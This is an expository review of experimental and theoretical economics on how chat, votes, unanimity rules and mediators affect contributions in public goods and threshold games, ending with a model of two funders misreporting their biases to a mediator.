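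When Costa and Moreira ran the game in a laboratory, people contributed even without messages, contrary to the theory. Messages did not make pairs more likely to get the good, but they reduced spending on projects that failed, mainly because pairs could agree to contribute nothing when one member did not want the project. People given a longer list of messages used it as though it offered only yes and no.

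Two other theoretical results support this conclusion. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, listeners who hear a player's public message can form at most two different average estimates of that player's private type, however many messages are available. Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, considers talk over many rounds. If the group can exclude people who don't pay (a club good), enough rounds of talk can produce the efficient result. Members who value the good less offer to contribute early on and drop out later if the total looks too low. If the group cannot exclude anyone, talk conveys no information in any equilibrium.

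These theorems concern what people reveal about themselves. They fit the failure of numerical messages in the three-person experiment better than they fit the success of chat. Costa and Moreira's game has two players and always needs both to contribute, so the players never have to decide who can be excused. In the three-person game, the group also has to choose which two will contribute, and selfish people can do that without revealing anything about themselves.

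Groups can sometimes choose the pair without talking. In *It's Your Turn*, Riyanto and Roy (2017) had groups of three play a threshold game repeatedly in silence. When all members had the same endowment, they took turns providing the good. They seldom did so when endowments were private or when taking turns conflicted with efficiency. Letting members decide when to move reduced the number of rounds in which they failed to coordinate. Open chat, unlike simultaneous messages, similarly lets one person speak first and the others adjust.

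### Words against numbers in the linear game

Open discussion also works better than exchanging numbers in the linear game, where the group doesn't have to choose which two members pay. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002), students at Brown University played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each member received ten experimental dollars a round, and every dollar put in the group account paid each member 0.4 dollars. Each member earned 16 a round if everyone gave everything and 10 if nobody gave.

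Some groups did not communicate. Others talked face to face for five minutes before the first round, within earshot of the experimenters, who banned threats and offers of side payments. Others used an anonymous computer chat room. A fourth set of groups could only announce possible contributions as numbers, which members could revise as the others' numbers came in. In every treatment, members saw each other member's contribution, but the experimenters shuffled the identifying labels every round so nobody could follow one person's record.

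Face-to-face talk and the chat room both raised contributions and earnings substantially, while numerical announcements had almost no net effect on either. The chat room and the numerical treatment both ran on computers and hid people's identities, so the difference between them must come from the words rather than from faces or tone of voice.

In a second version of each treatment, members could pay 25 cents to reduce another member's earnings by a dollar. Face-to-face talk alone worked so well that this option made no significant difference to contributions. Chat-room groups contributed significantly more with the option, almost as much as the face-to-face groups, but their earnings did not rise significantly. So the chat room was probably a little less effective than meeting in person. Brosig and colleagues, whose earlier experiment Bochet and colleagues discuss, considered the difference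 more important. They found large effects from face-to-face talk and video conferences, and concluded that tone of voice, facial expression and body language account for much of them.

Too few chances to respond does not fully explain why the numerical announcements failed. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* compares groups of four that could adjust their actual contributions continuously for ten minutes with groups that could do so at only ten points in that time. Continuous adjustment helped less than it does in simpler social dilemmas, and the data suggested widespread coordination problems. Actual contributions are more informative than announced ones, but members evidently could not tell from them what the group was aiming for.

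### Face to face, Facebook and text chat

If communication works mainly through words, the medium should matter little. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2016) tested this in *Facebook-to-Facebook* with 124 students at a US university. Groups of four played ten rounds of a linear public goods game in which each player had ten tokens and every token contributed returned 0.5 to each member. The experimenters then formed new groups and gave most of them ten minutes to communicate around a table, through posts in a private Facebook group or by online chat. The new groups played ten more rounds without further communication.

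| | Groups | Average contribution before | Average contribution after | Players giving all ten tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 | 7% |
| Face to face | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 | 99% |
| Facebook | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 | 88% |
| Online chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 | 91% |

The three kinds of conversation did not differ significantly in their effects. Of the 25 groups that communicated, 23 agreed that everyone would give everything, and 23 kept to full contributions until the second-to-last round, with only occasional lapses. Many people stopped in the last round, which shows they understood that they could earn more by giving nothing. A member whose three groupmates each gave ten tokens would earn 20 by also giving ten and 25 by giving nothing.

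These results are strong evidence that a single written conversation can sustain giving in a small group of young people who are used to writing to each other. They are weaker evidence that meeting in person has no advantage, because contributions after face-to-face talk were almost at the maximum of ten, which left little room for a difference to show, and seven to ten groups per treatment can reveal only large differences. Contributions also rose more in the face-to-face groups (6.0 tokens) than in the chat groups (4.3), partly because the chat groups started higher. A harder game, with a lower return or no advance agreement on the obvious target of ten, might reveal a difference between the media.

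### When the speaker and the listener want different things

In a linear game, a group that talks has an obvious plan that benefits all its members. Free text might be less useful, or even harmful, when the speaker wants to steer the listener. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) studied that situation in a sender-receiver game, not a public goods game. The sender sees a secret number between −100 and 100 and sends a message to the receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver earns most by picking the secret number, while the sender earns most if the receiver picks a number that is higher than the secret number by a fixed amount, 80 in the first 15 rounds and 40 in the next 15.

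When the gap is 80, the theory predicts that messages will be worthless. The receiver knows that the sender wants to exaggerate, so in the only equilibrium the receiver ignores the message and picks 0. People in earlier experiments had conveyed more information than the theory predicts, and Minozzi and Woon suspected that this was because senders had to state a number. To test this, they had some of their 74 participants choose a number on a slider and others type whatever they liked.

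Typed messages were more informative. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. When the gap was 80, the receiver's choice fell between the two players' ideal numbers, where neither can gain without the other losing, in about 62% of rounds with text and 45% with numbers. Senders got most of the benefit. With the larger gap, text raised their earnings by $1.16 on average, while receivers gained 14 cents, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero.

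Minozzi and Woon show that the advantage of free-form messages does not depend on a group having a shared plan to discuss. Their experiment also suggests a risk for public goods groups, where the most persuasive writers may be the ones who do not contribute. But a sender writing to a silent receiver has more control than a member of a chat where everyone can reply.

### Group size and the average effect of talk

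Almost all of these experiments used groups of three or four. Feltovich and Grossman (2015), in *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?*, varied the size from 2 to 15 in a threshold game that each group played once. An earlier version, *How does the effect of communication vary with group size?* (2014), describes the game as a stag hunt with many players. In one treatment, every member chose a suggestion, such as "Everyone should choose X", and the group then saw one picked at random. In a second, members chose suggestions that nobody saw, which controls for any effect that choosing a suggestion has by itself on how people play. A third treatment had no suggestions.

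The suggestions increased cooperation and earnings, but the benefit fell sharply as groups grew. Broadcasting everyone's suggestions instead of just one produced a similar decline, so a lack of suggestions does not fully explain it. A likely reason is that a player who depends on more people must be more confident in each of them, which also makes the minimum-effort game harder for large groups.

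In *Group size and common value public goods*, each member has a private clue to how much contributions will return. Messages improved decisions more in larger groups than in smaller ones, even though members of larger groups misreported their clues slightly more often. In this game, each extra member adds information, and one liar among many honest people does little damage. In a stag hunt, by contrast, one person who ignores the suggestion can ruin the result for everyone.

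The same distinction may explain why talk helped more in larger groups in Balliet's meta-analysis. In a linear game, when one member breaks an agreement, each of the others loses a fraction of the amount withheld, and the rest of the group's contributions keep their value. The other well-known review, by Sally (1995), covers 37 experiments. According to Bochet and colleagues, it found that face-to-face talk often led people to contribute their entire endowments.

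Both reviews mostly cover social dilemmas, in which more cooperation is always better for the group, so their averages do not carry over directly to threshold games. If a good needs only two payers, a conversation that persuades a third person to pay raises the cooperation rate but wastes a payment.

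## Which parts of a discussion raise contributions?

Groups that chat freely usually contribute more than groups that only exchange numbers, but a chat can contain explanations of the game, proposals, promises and jokes. To find out which of these matter, researchers have usually sorted the messages into categories and checked which categories go with high contributions.

### Why chat logs can mislead

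The trouble with this method is that groups choose what they say, and groups that would cooperate anyway may talk differently. Suppose ten keen groups would give 70 points and ten reluctant groups 30, whatever anyone says. If nine of the keen groups and three of the reluctant ones exchange promises, the groups that promised will average 60 points and the others 35. Promises will appear to raise contributions by 25 points, although they had no effect.

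*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) codes messages this way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one sample, players cooperated in 88.5% of decisions that followed a promise and 81% of other decisions, a gap that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.026). In another sample, the figures were 84.6% and 78.1%, but chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.27). Neither result can show whether promising changed what people did or whether people who already meant to cooperate were more likely to promise.

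Message counts have the same weakness. *Structuring Communication Effectively* (Koessler, Ortiz-Riomalo and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier experiments of this kind. In one, more than half of the coded statements were about specific strategies and only 3% to 4% confirmed a group decision. In another, all the groups exchanged promises. Koessler and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled what group members could learn and say to each other.

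### Four elements, added step by step

The 560 participants, students in Osnabrück, formed 140 groups of four and played a linear public goods game. Each member received 20 points a round and earned

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the group's total contributions),

where *g* is the member's own contribution. If everyone gave everything, the total was 80 and each member earned 32, compared with 20 if nobody gave. A member who kept everything while the other three gave everything earned 44 and left the others with 24. After each round, members saw the group's total but not who had given what. The groups played ten rounds, 20 groups then went through each of seven treatments, and the same groups played ten more rounds.

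The review had found four elements that recurred in successful conversations, usually in the same order. Koessler and colleagues turned each one into a task that participants did at a computer.

For *problem awareness*, members saw a chart of their own group's contributions so far, then a curve of the decline typical of such games. A short text explained that people who dislike free-riding cut their contributions when they notice it. For *strategies*, members could look as often as they liked at three ways of playing: everyone gives everything, everyone gives nothing, or everyone gives whatever they want. The screen showed what each way would earn for the members and the group, including the case where one person free-rides on three full contributors.

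For *agreement*, members cast non-binding votes on which of these strategies they wanted their group to follow. If all four chose full contributions, the voting ended. Otherwise they saw the result and voted again, and if anybody had changed their mind, they voted a third and final time. For *ratification*, members of groups in which a majority had voted for full contributions could promise to follow that strategy by typing "I promise to contribute 20 points in all subsequent rounds". The group then saw who had promised.

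Koessler and colleagues tested only the first two elements on their own, because members can't vote on strategies they haven't seen or ratify a plan they haven't chosen. The other treatments combined elements, allowed a 10-minute text chat, or allowed no communication. The table shows average group contributions out of a possible 80.

| | Rounds 1–10 | First round afterwards | All ten rounds afterwards | Share of later rounds in which the group gave the full 80 |
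|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 33.4 | 38.0 | 30.2 | 4% |
| Problem awareness | 40.7 | 53.0 | 44.8 | 6.5% |
| Strategies | 31.4 | 57.8 | 38.7 | 12% |
| Strategies and vote | 33.5 | 68.9 | 52.5 | 27.5% |
| Problem awareness, strategies and vote | 42.2 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 51% |
| Full set, including the promise | 34.2 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 69% |
| Free chat | 31.0 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 83% |

Information alone, whether the explanation or the display of strategies, did not raise contributions significantly once Koessler and colleagues controlled for groups' starting contributions. The explanation may have had little effect because it came from the experimenters. An earlier experiment had found that advice helped only when it came from a peer.

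Adding the vote to the display of strategies clearly raised contributions, from 38.7 points to 52.5. Both treatments gave members the same facts about the game, but members also learned from the vote what their groupmates wanted, which is useful to conditional cooperators.

The explanation of the problem seems to have raised contributions more when combined with the vote than alone. Groups that received it before the strategies and the vote averaged 70.0 points, 17.5 more than groups that did not. Part of this gap is due to chance in how the groups were formed, because the groups with the explanation were already giving about nine points more in the first ten rounds. The explanation still made a significant difference in a regression that controls for this (p = 0.008).

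### Did the full set match free chat?

The chat groups contributed more than the groups that went through all four elements, and the difference is significant in a simple rank test (p = 0.04). It is no longer significant in the regression (p = 0.14), a change that Koessler and colleagues attribute to the unequal starting levels.

Starting contributions probably explain little of chat's lead. The chat groups started about three points lower, and each extra point at the start goes with roughly 0.64 extra points later. Adjusting for this gap gives chat a lead of about 9.5 points, between its lead in later contributions (7.5) and its lead in the increase from the start (10.7). The regression estimate is about 12 points.

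The lead did not shrink, but its estimate became less certain. One likely reason is that the regression assumes groups at the maximum of 80 might have given more if allowed. Chat groups were at the maximum in 83% of rounds, so the data contain little information about how much more they would have given. With only 20 groups in each treatment, a p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that the two procedures work equally well. The full set came close to free chat but probably fell somewhat short.

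Much of the shortfall appeared over time. Contributions declined in every treatment, but the chat groups held steady until the last two rounds, when people in these games typically stop giving. Excluding those two rounds, contributions fell no faster in the chat groups, or in the groups that had the explanation, the strategies and the vote, than in groups that had not communicated. Contributions fell significantly faster in groups that had also typed promises.

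Koessler and colleagues suggest that broken promises disappointed people. This is plausible because members knew who had promised and saw the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had broken a promise but not who. The promise may have pushed groups towards extremes. Groups with the promise gave the full 80 more often than groups that had everything except the promise (69% of rounds against 51%), but their average contribution was slightly lower and varied more between groups.

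Research assistants coded the chat's 893 messages to see what else they contained. About 42% matched one of the four elements, and a similar share was small talk, such as greetings, jokes and remarks about the weather. Koessler and colleagues had set out to avoid this kind of after-the-fact coding, which can only suggest what to test next. They speculate that small talk builds trust or a sense of belonging to a group, but they also cite a 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues in which conversation unrelated to the task did not promote cooperation. Small talk might still help a group that also has a plan.

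How often a topic came up was again a poor guide to its effect on contributions. Only 4% of the coded messages concerned the problem itself, but explaining the problem raised contributions considerably once a group also had strategies and a vote.

### What the experiment leaves open

The best plan in the game was obviously for everybody to give all 20 points. Real groups often have to find a plan first, or choose between several that favour different people. The players also had the same resources and gained equally from the good.

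The voting procedure also favored full contributions. Only a unanimous first vote for full contributions ended the voting at once, and after any other result members had to think again. Koessler and colleagues call this a weak normative nudge and included it on purpose, since an outside facilitator would want the group to do well. The effect of "agreement" therefore combines learning what others want with a hint from the experimenters about the right answer. The promise was similarly available only for full contributions.

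The elements may also work differently under other rules. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Whether members could communicate was the best predictor of when letting them punish each other made groups better off. The ranking of the four elements may therefore not carry over to groups that can, for example, fine free-riders.

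### Requiring everyone to agree on who pays

In a threshold game the group also has to divide the cost. Alberti and Cartwright studied groups of five in which the good was worth 50 tokens to each member and cost 125 in total. An equal split of 25 each seems the natural choice among the more than four million equilibria in which the group gets the good. Alberti and Cartwright tested a rule under which every member writes down what all five should pay, and the group gets the good only if the five lists are identical and each adds up to at least 125. Otherwise, everyone keeps their money.

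This makes the task harder, since the group now needs matching lists as well as enough money. Alberti and Cartwright prove that it also makes the equal split stand out. They use Robert Sugden's theory, in which advice is *collectively rational* if any departure from it leaves every member worse off. No advice meets this standard in an ordinary threshold game. If the advice is 25 each but Ana gives 15 and Ben gives 35, Ana does better than if both had followed it.

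Under the full-agreement rule, the equal split does meet the standard, as long as members cannot tell each other apart. Suppose Ana writes a list in which she pays nothing and the other four share the cost. She succeeds only if each of the other four independently guesses that Ana is the one to excuse. Each has four candidates, so the chance is 1 in 4⁴, or 1 in 256. Her expected gain is about 0.2 tokens, compared with 25 if everybody writes down the equal split.

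Alberti and Cartwright tested this with 215 people at the University of Kent. In the comparison groups, members also wrote lists for everybody, but only the amount each person wrote for themselves counted and the rest served as suggestions. The session had three parts of ten rounds, with new groups in each part and increasingly unequal endowments. Combining two versions of each treatment, which differed in whether members knew who had which endowment, gives these success rates:

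| | Rounds 1–5, lists as suggestions | Rounds 1–5, full agreement required | Rounds 6–10, lists as suggestions | Rounds 6–10, full agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1: all have 55 | 65% | 18% | 53% | 51% |
| Part 2: three have 45, two have 70 | 49% | 23% | 54% | 68% |
| Part 3: three have 25, two have 100 | 44% | 43% | 44% | 78% |

Almost no group agreed in the first round of each part, but by the tenth round 56%, 67% and 73% of groups did so in the three parts. About half of the groups under the full-agreement rule (27 of 52) succeeded in every round after their first success, compared with 6 of the 51 groups that used lists as suggestions. When a group failed under the full-agreement rule, its members had mostly offered enough money but had written different lists.

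In the first part, the full-agreement rule led groups to miss many early successes and brought no later advantage. A later advantage appeared only in the second and third parts, when endowments were unequal and people had more practice in reaching agreement. Every session ran the parts in the same order, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of inequality and practice. Over all 30 rounds, groups under the rule succeeded slightly less often than the comparison groups.

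Most groups that agreed chose to pay 25 each, even in the third part, where this left three members with 50 tokens and the other two with 125. Members seem to have accepted the unequal result because 25 each was the easiest agreement to name.

The rule also needs an institution that can stop the project. Alberti and Cartwright compare it to a block of flats where no resident can alter the building without everyone else's consent. In climate negotiations, by contrast, any country can cut its emissions whether or not the others agree.

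### Unanimous votes, with and without force

In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017) tested a version that needs no such institution. Before each round, groups of four held one vote on what each member should contribute. Agreement had to be unanimous and was not binding. Contributions were not refunded, and the threshold was equally likely to be 12 or 16 units. Groups reached agreement about two-thirds of the time, and members mostly complied.

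In some groups, each unit cost two members 1 token and the other two 3 tokens. It would have been cheapest for the low-cost members to contribute all 16 units, leaving the group with 204 tokens. Groups that reached an agreement instead had every member spend the same amount, which leaves 196 tokens.

Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had no vote. *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games* (Feige, 2016) describes the same pattern in a linear game by Gallier and colleagues. A failed vote may well discourage people by showing them that their group is divided. But the experiments did not assign groups to fail, and groups that could not agree may have been less cooperative from the start. As with the chat logs, this leaves the harm done by a failed vote uncertain.

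The high compliance in the climate experiment fits the earlier argument about assignments that collect just enough money. That argument does not apply to linear games. Feige reports that in a linear game by Kroll and colleagues, a non-binding majority vote raised contributions only slightly, and contributions still declined later. Contributions rose significantly when the vote was binding or when members could punish people who broke the agreement.

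Feige also tested a binding unanimous vote in a threshold game with refunds. Members of each group of four proposed complete lists of payments and then voted on them. If all four voted for the same list, it took effect immediately. Otherwise they tried again, up to ten times, and if they still disagreed, nobody paid. Of the 26 groups, 25 collected exactly the 16 units they needed.

The comparison groups also did well. They played the game ten times without a vote, and by the last round 24 of 27 reached the threshold. The vote most clearly changed how members divided the cost. In groups where two members had 33 tokens and two had 27, eight of the nine voting groups chose payments that left everybody with equal earnings. Of the nine groups without a vote, only one ended with equal earnings, and five settled on equal contributions. Alberti and Cartwright's groups also needed unanimity but mostly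 chose equal contributions, so a unanimity rule does not always lead to the same idea of a fair split.

Voting in stages does not seem to help much. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) found that a binding unanimous vote raised total contributions when the threshold was uncertain. Splitting the vote into one on the total and another on the individual shares made no difference.

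### Voting on the target alone

A group can also vote on a goal and let each member decide how much to contribute. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) started from a linear game with groups of three, in which each member had 20 points and every point contributed returned half a point to each of them. They then added a minimum total of 21, 39 or 57 points, and a group that fell short got nothing from the project. Some groups had the minimum imposed on them and others chose it by majority vote. When a group fell short, its members got back none, half or all of their contributions, depending on the treatment. The 210 participants received no feedback between decisions, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

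Higher imposed targets led people to give more, but often not enough to reach the target. Without refunds, average contributions rose from 6.4 points with no target to 14.5 points with a target of 57, which required 19 from each member. Only 17% of groups reached that target, and average earnings fell from 23.2 points to 7.9. With full refunds, targets made almost no difference to earnings.

When both of the other group members had voted for a target, rather than only one of them, people expected those two to give 4.5 points more in total and gave 1.8 points more themselves. People who had voted for a target also gave more than those who had voted against it. Rauchdobler and colleagues attribute most of this difference to a sense of commitment, because yes voters gave well above what their own expectations justified. But these effects were too small to raise earnings, and groups that voted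 for a target earned about the same as groups that had one imposed on them.

Members also overestimated the other two members' combined contribution by 2.1 points. A vote for an ambitious target can encourage this, because members learn that others like the goal but not whether they will contribute to it. Each target divided evenly by three, but members still had to guess whether the others would contribute a third each.

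### What a facilitator could copy

A facilitator could use the first three of Koessler and colleagues' four elements almost unchanged: explain why contributions tend to fall, show what each person would earn under a few plans, then hold a vote and let people vote again after seeing the result. All four elements took participants about ten minutes.

The plans should say what each member will pay. Groups that voted only on a target often missed it, while Feige's groups, which voted on complete lists of contributions, almost always contributed the right amount. The experiments differed in other ways too, since Feige's votes were binding and his groups had up to ten attempts. But when a plan states each member's share, members also don't have to guess how to divide the target.

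Relying on a single vote to reach unanimity is risky. Alberti and Cartwright's groups needed several rounds to agree, and in the climate experiment the groups that failed to agree did badly. A facilitator who wants everybody's consent should therefore allow time for several votes and decide beforehand what happens if none succeeds. With refunds, members lose less money when an attempt fails. Giving every member a veto is better suited to groups that will meet many times than to groups that will decide only once.

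The typed promise was associated with more rounds of full contributions but also with a faster decline in contributions. Players could not see who had broken their promise. Reporting each member's payments might prevent the faster decline, though Koessler and colleagues did not test this.

The designer of the proposal form also influences who pays. Alberti and Cartwright note that if members proposed percentages of their endowments instead of sums of money, their theorem would select equal percentages. In the third part of their experiment, that would have moved most of the cost to the two richer members.

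It may be simplest to just let a small group of similar people talk. Koessler and colleagues expect structure to be more useful where groups are large, the problem is complicated or a few people dominate the discussion. They cite Cardenas and colleagues' study of Colombian and Kenyan watersheds, in which people kept their agreements but had trouble reaching them.

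## What can a mediator do that direct talk cannot?

A mediator can propose an answer to a group that would otherwise have to find its own by voting or talking. For the three people who each value a good at 10 and get it if two of them pay 4, the mediator could be a fourth person with no stake in the good and no power over anyone. The mediator draws two of the three names at random and recommends that those two pay.

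If everyone follows the recommendation, the group always gets the good and nobody wastes a payment. Each of the three members earns about 7.33 on average, the same as if they took turns. In the better of the two equilibria in which everyone pays with the same probability, each earns about 5.24.

Nobody has a reason to ignore the mediator, because whichever two players it names, the outcome in which those two pay and the rest do not is an equilibrium. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. A combination of actions is chosen at random, each player receives their own part as a suggestion, and no player gains by departing from it while the others follow theirs.

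The definition also excludes some plans that would benefit both players. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a lone cooperator earns 0 and the other player earns 6. Tossing a coin to decide who cooperates alone would earn each of them 3 on average, but the player told to cooperate earns 0 by obeying and 1 by refusing, so the plan fails. For the same reason, no recommendation can get selfish players to contribute in a linear public goods game.

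### Why a mediator might whisper

The mediator in the three-person game could announce the two names to the whole room, or the group could draw the names from a hat without a mediator. Keeping the names secret would not improve the result, because the group as a whole earns most when exactly two people pay, and the draw already guarantees that.

In other games secrecy does help. Aumann uses a two-player game known as "chicken", which has the structure of a small contribution problem if the cautious action stands for contributing. Ana's earnings come first:

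| | Ben contributes | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Ana contributes | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana holds back | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, only one player contributes. In a third, each contributes with probability two-thirds and earns about 4.67 on average. A public coin toss between the first two would give each player 4.5 on average.

A mediator who speaks to each player privately can do better by choosing with equal probability among "both contribute", "only Ana contributes" and "only Ben contributes". If Ana hears "contribute", Ben is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so she expects 4 from contributing and 3.5 from holding back. If she hears "hold back", she knows that Ben will contribute, so she earns 7 by holding back instead of 6 by contributing. Both players follow the advice and earn 5 on average, more than any public lottery over the equilibria could give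 both of them. The plan works only if neither player knows what the other was told. If Ana knew that Ben was about to contribute, she would hold back, and the best of the three outcomes, in which both contribute, would not occur.

Such gains are not available in every game. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews work by Moulin and colleagues on a class of two-player games, including some public goods games, in which correlated equilibria offer the players nothing beyond the ordinary equilibria. The players can do substantially better if they promise to follow the mediator's recommendation before hearing it, but someone must then enforce the promise.

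### Reporting to the mediator

So far the mediator has known as much as everyone else. Often the members know things the mediator needs, such as their own costs, so the mediator has to ask, and the members may lie.

The imaginary chair who set the upper limit on what open chat could achieve was a mediator of this kind. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) describes the general version, in which the mediator draws the private recommendations according to a known rule. The result is a *communication equilibrium* if no player can gain by lying, disobeying a recommendation, or doing both. *An approach to communication equilibria* (Forges, 1986) and *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) developed the idea.

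These schemes are hard to design because a member can combine lying with disobedience. A member might report a high cost to avoid contributing, then refuse if the mediator asks them to contribute anyway. The scheme has to make lying, disobeying, and doing both unprofitable.

The argument that a chair can reproduce any conversation also applies to any procedure a third party could run, however many rounds of questions and coded answers it has. Economists call this the *revelation principle*. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and Myerson with the most general one. Because of this principle, researchers who want to know the most that a third party without power can achieve need to check only schemes in which members report honestly once and then do as the mediator recommends.

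The principle guarantees that honest and obedient behaviour is *an* equilibrium of the right scheme, but not that people will reach it. As Koessler and Skreta point out in *Informed communication equilibrium* (2026), players can disregard a mediator's messages, as they can any other cheap talk.

### Doing without the mediator

A group can sometimes do the mediator's job itself. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want to choose at random which of them to excuse, but do not trust any one of them to make the draw. Each writes down 1, 2 or 3, and they reveal their numbers together. They add the numbers and divide by 3. A remainder of 1 excuses Ana, 2 excuses Ben, and 0 excuses Carla. If the other two pick at random, Ana's choice of number does not affect her chances. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*, because no single participant can bias the result. It fails if someone can see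 the others' numbers before choosing.

Direct talk can replace a mediator who keeps secrets, but this is harder with only two players. *Universal Mechanisms* (Forges, 1990) constructs a scheme of plain conversation that can do whatever any communication mechanism can in games with at least four players. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) gives a version for five or more players that ends after a finite number of rounds. *Implementation of communication equilibria by correlated cheap talk* (2013) shows that two players can also match a mediator, but they need related private signals before they start talking, and their conversation may have no fixed length.

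These theorems show what is possible in principle, but a village committee is unlikely to run such a protocol. A mediator may therefore be useful to a large group simply because it is easier to use. But the theoretical need for a mediator is greatest in very small groups, and the best-known theorem on mediators and public goods concerns a group of two.

### Two funders and two areas

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park (2021), in *Coordinating Public Good Provision by Mediated Communication*, consider two funders that each have a budget of 1 to divide between two areas, A and B. The areas have equal needs, so the best total for each is 1. If the funders together put *a* into area A, the loss to society is (1 − *a*)². They must spend their whole budgets, so any excess in A leaves a shortfall in B.

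Each funder is neutral, favours A or favours B. The three types are equally likely, and each funder knows only their own. A neutral funder wants A to receive exactly 1 in total, one who favours A wants it to receive 1 + *h*, and one who favours B wants it to receive 1 + *l*, where *l* is negative. A funder's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the total A receives and the total they want. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park assume that both biases are below one-eighth of a budget and that the bias towards A is the larger.

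Suppose *h* = 0.10 and *l* = −0.07, and the funders are Ana and Ben. Each estimates what the other will put into A and contributes the rest of the total they want. If they don't communicate and both use the same strategy, a neutral funder puts 0.495 into A, one who favours A puts in 0.595, and one who favours B puts in 0.425. The average is 0.505, so a neutral funder, who wants a total of 1, contributes the remaining 0.495.

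The funders' biases add up when they lean the same way, even though none of them is trying to keep money back and they roughly agree on the goal. A receives 1.19 if both favour A and 0.85 if both favour B.

### Why each biased funder poses as the opposite

Suppose the funders tell each other what they prefer, and each believes the other. If Ana favours A and Ben is neutral, Ben knows that she will put money into A, so he puts everything into B. Ana puts her whole budget into A, which then receives exactly 1. This is ideal for society, but A's total is 0.10 less than Ana wants, and she has no money left to add.

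Now suppose Ana claims to favour B. Ben expects her to neglect A and puts his whole budget there. Ana adds 0.10 and gets precisely the 1.10 she wanted. The lie never leaves her worse off, whatever Ben prefers:

| Ben's true preference, which he reports honestly | Total in A if Ana is honest | Total in A if she claims to favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Favours B | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.10 |
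| Favours A | 1.10 | 1.10 |

(In the top right-hand case, Ben thinks they both favour B and plans for an even split.) A funder who favours B likewise has a reason to claim to favour A. Ben then leaves A to her, and she puts in only 0.93.

Vaguer messages fail for the same reason. Suppose one message made Ben think Ana more likely to favour A than her other messages did. An Ana who favours A would have to send it at least some of the time. But she would gain most from the message that most suggests she favours B, just as an Ana who favours B would gain most from this one. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park prove that no equilibrium can keep both types from switching messages. Every message therefore leaves Ben expecting the same average bias, and the totals in each area are the same as without any messages.

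This holds even if the biases are tiny, which is surprising because in Crawford and Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, from 1982, a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's can convey something useful. In that model, only the listener acts, so a speaker who exaggerates too much ends up worse off when the listener overshoots. Ana also has a budget, so if her lie makes Ben put too much into A, she can put in less herself. Shrinking the bias from 0.10 to 0.001 reduces what she gains from lying, but it doesn't give her a reason not to lie.

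### Admitting a bias without its direction

Funders lie about the direction of their bias, so they could try saying only whether they are "biased" or "neutral". But a biased funder could then claim to be neutral. For example, two neutral funders might have fixed roles, with Ana always funding B and Ben always funding A. If Ana favoured A, she could claim to be neutral, wait for Ben to put his whole budget into A, and add 0.10.

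A jointly controlled lottery can discourage a funder from posing as neutral. Each neutral funder says "red" or "blue" at random, and both funders speak at the same time. Either colour means neutral. If the colours match, Ana puts everything into A and Ben puts everything into B, and if they differ, the two swap. Two honest neutral funders always reach the ideal split. If Ana favours A but poses as neutral, half the time she is assigned B and gets her 1.10 by diverting some money to A. The other half, she is assigned A while Ben spends his whole budget on B, and she falls 0.10 short.

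Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park show that this lottery keeps everyone honest only if *l* is at most about −0.81*h*, so the smaller bias must be at least about 81% as large as the bigger one. A funder with a smaller bias loses little in the bad half of the gamble, so it will take the gamble. With *h* = 0.10, the other bias would have to be at least 0.081 in size. At 0.07, direct talk has only the equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. They also doubt that two funders would come up with such a lottery on their own, and think a mediator would be more likely to arrange one.

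### What the mediator reveals and what it hides

Their mediator asks each funder privately for their type and then makes a public announcement according to a rule that both funders know in advance:

| What the funders report | What the mediator announces |
|---|---|
| Both neutral | Both are neutral, and each should fund one area, drawn at random |
| One biased, one neutral | The biased funder is biased |
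| Both biased | One of the two, picked at random, is biased |

The mediator never reveals the direction of a bias. Naming one funder also leaves the other's type uncertain. Suppose the mediator names Ana. Beforehand, there was a 2/9 chance that she was biased and Ben was neutral. There was a 4/9 chance that both were biased, and the mediator would name her in half of those cases, which adds another 2/9. Ben is therefore equally likely to be biased or neutral.

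The funders then work out their best allocations as before. An Ana who favours A would like to put 1.015 into A but has only 1, so she puts in 1. An Ana who favours B puts in 0.845. Ben expects about 0.92 from her, so he puts 0.078 into A if he is neutral, 0.178 if he favours A and 0.008 if he favours B. Ana has in effect taken on area A, and her budget limits her contribution if she wants to put in too much. The contributions of her two biased types differ by 0.155, compared with 0.17 in silence.

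Ana and Ben could not do this by talking openly. If both said "biased", both would know it and would go back to adding their biases together. Only someone who has heard both reports can repeat one and withhold the other.

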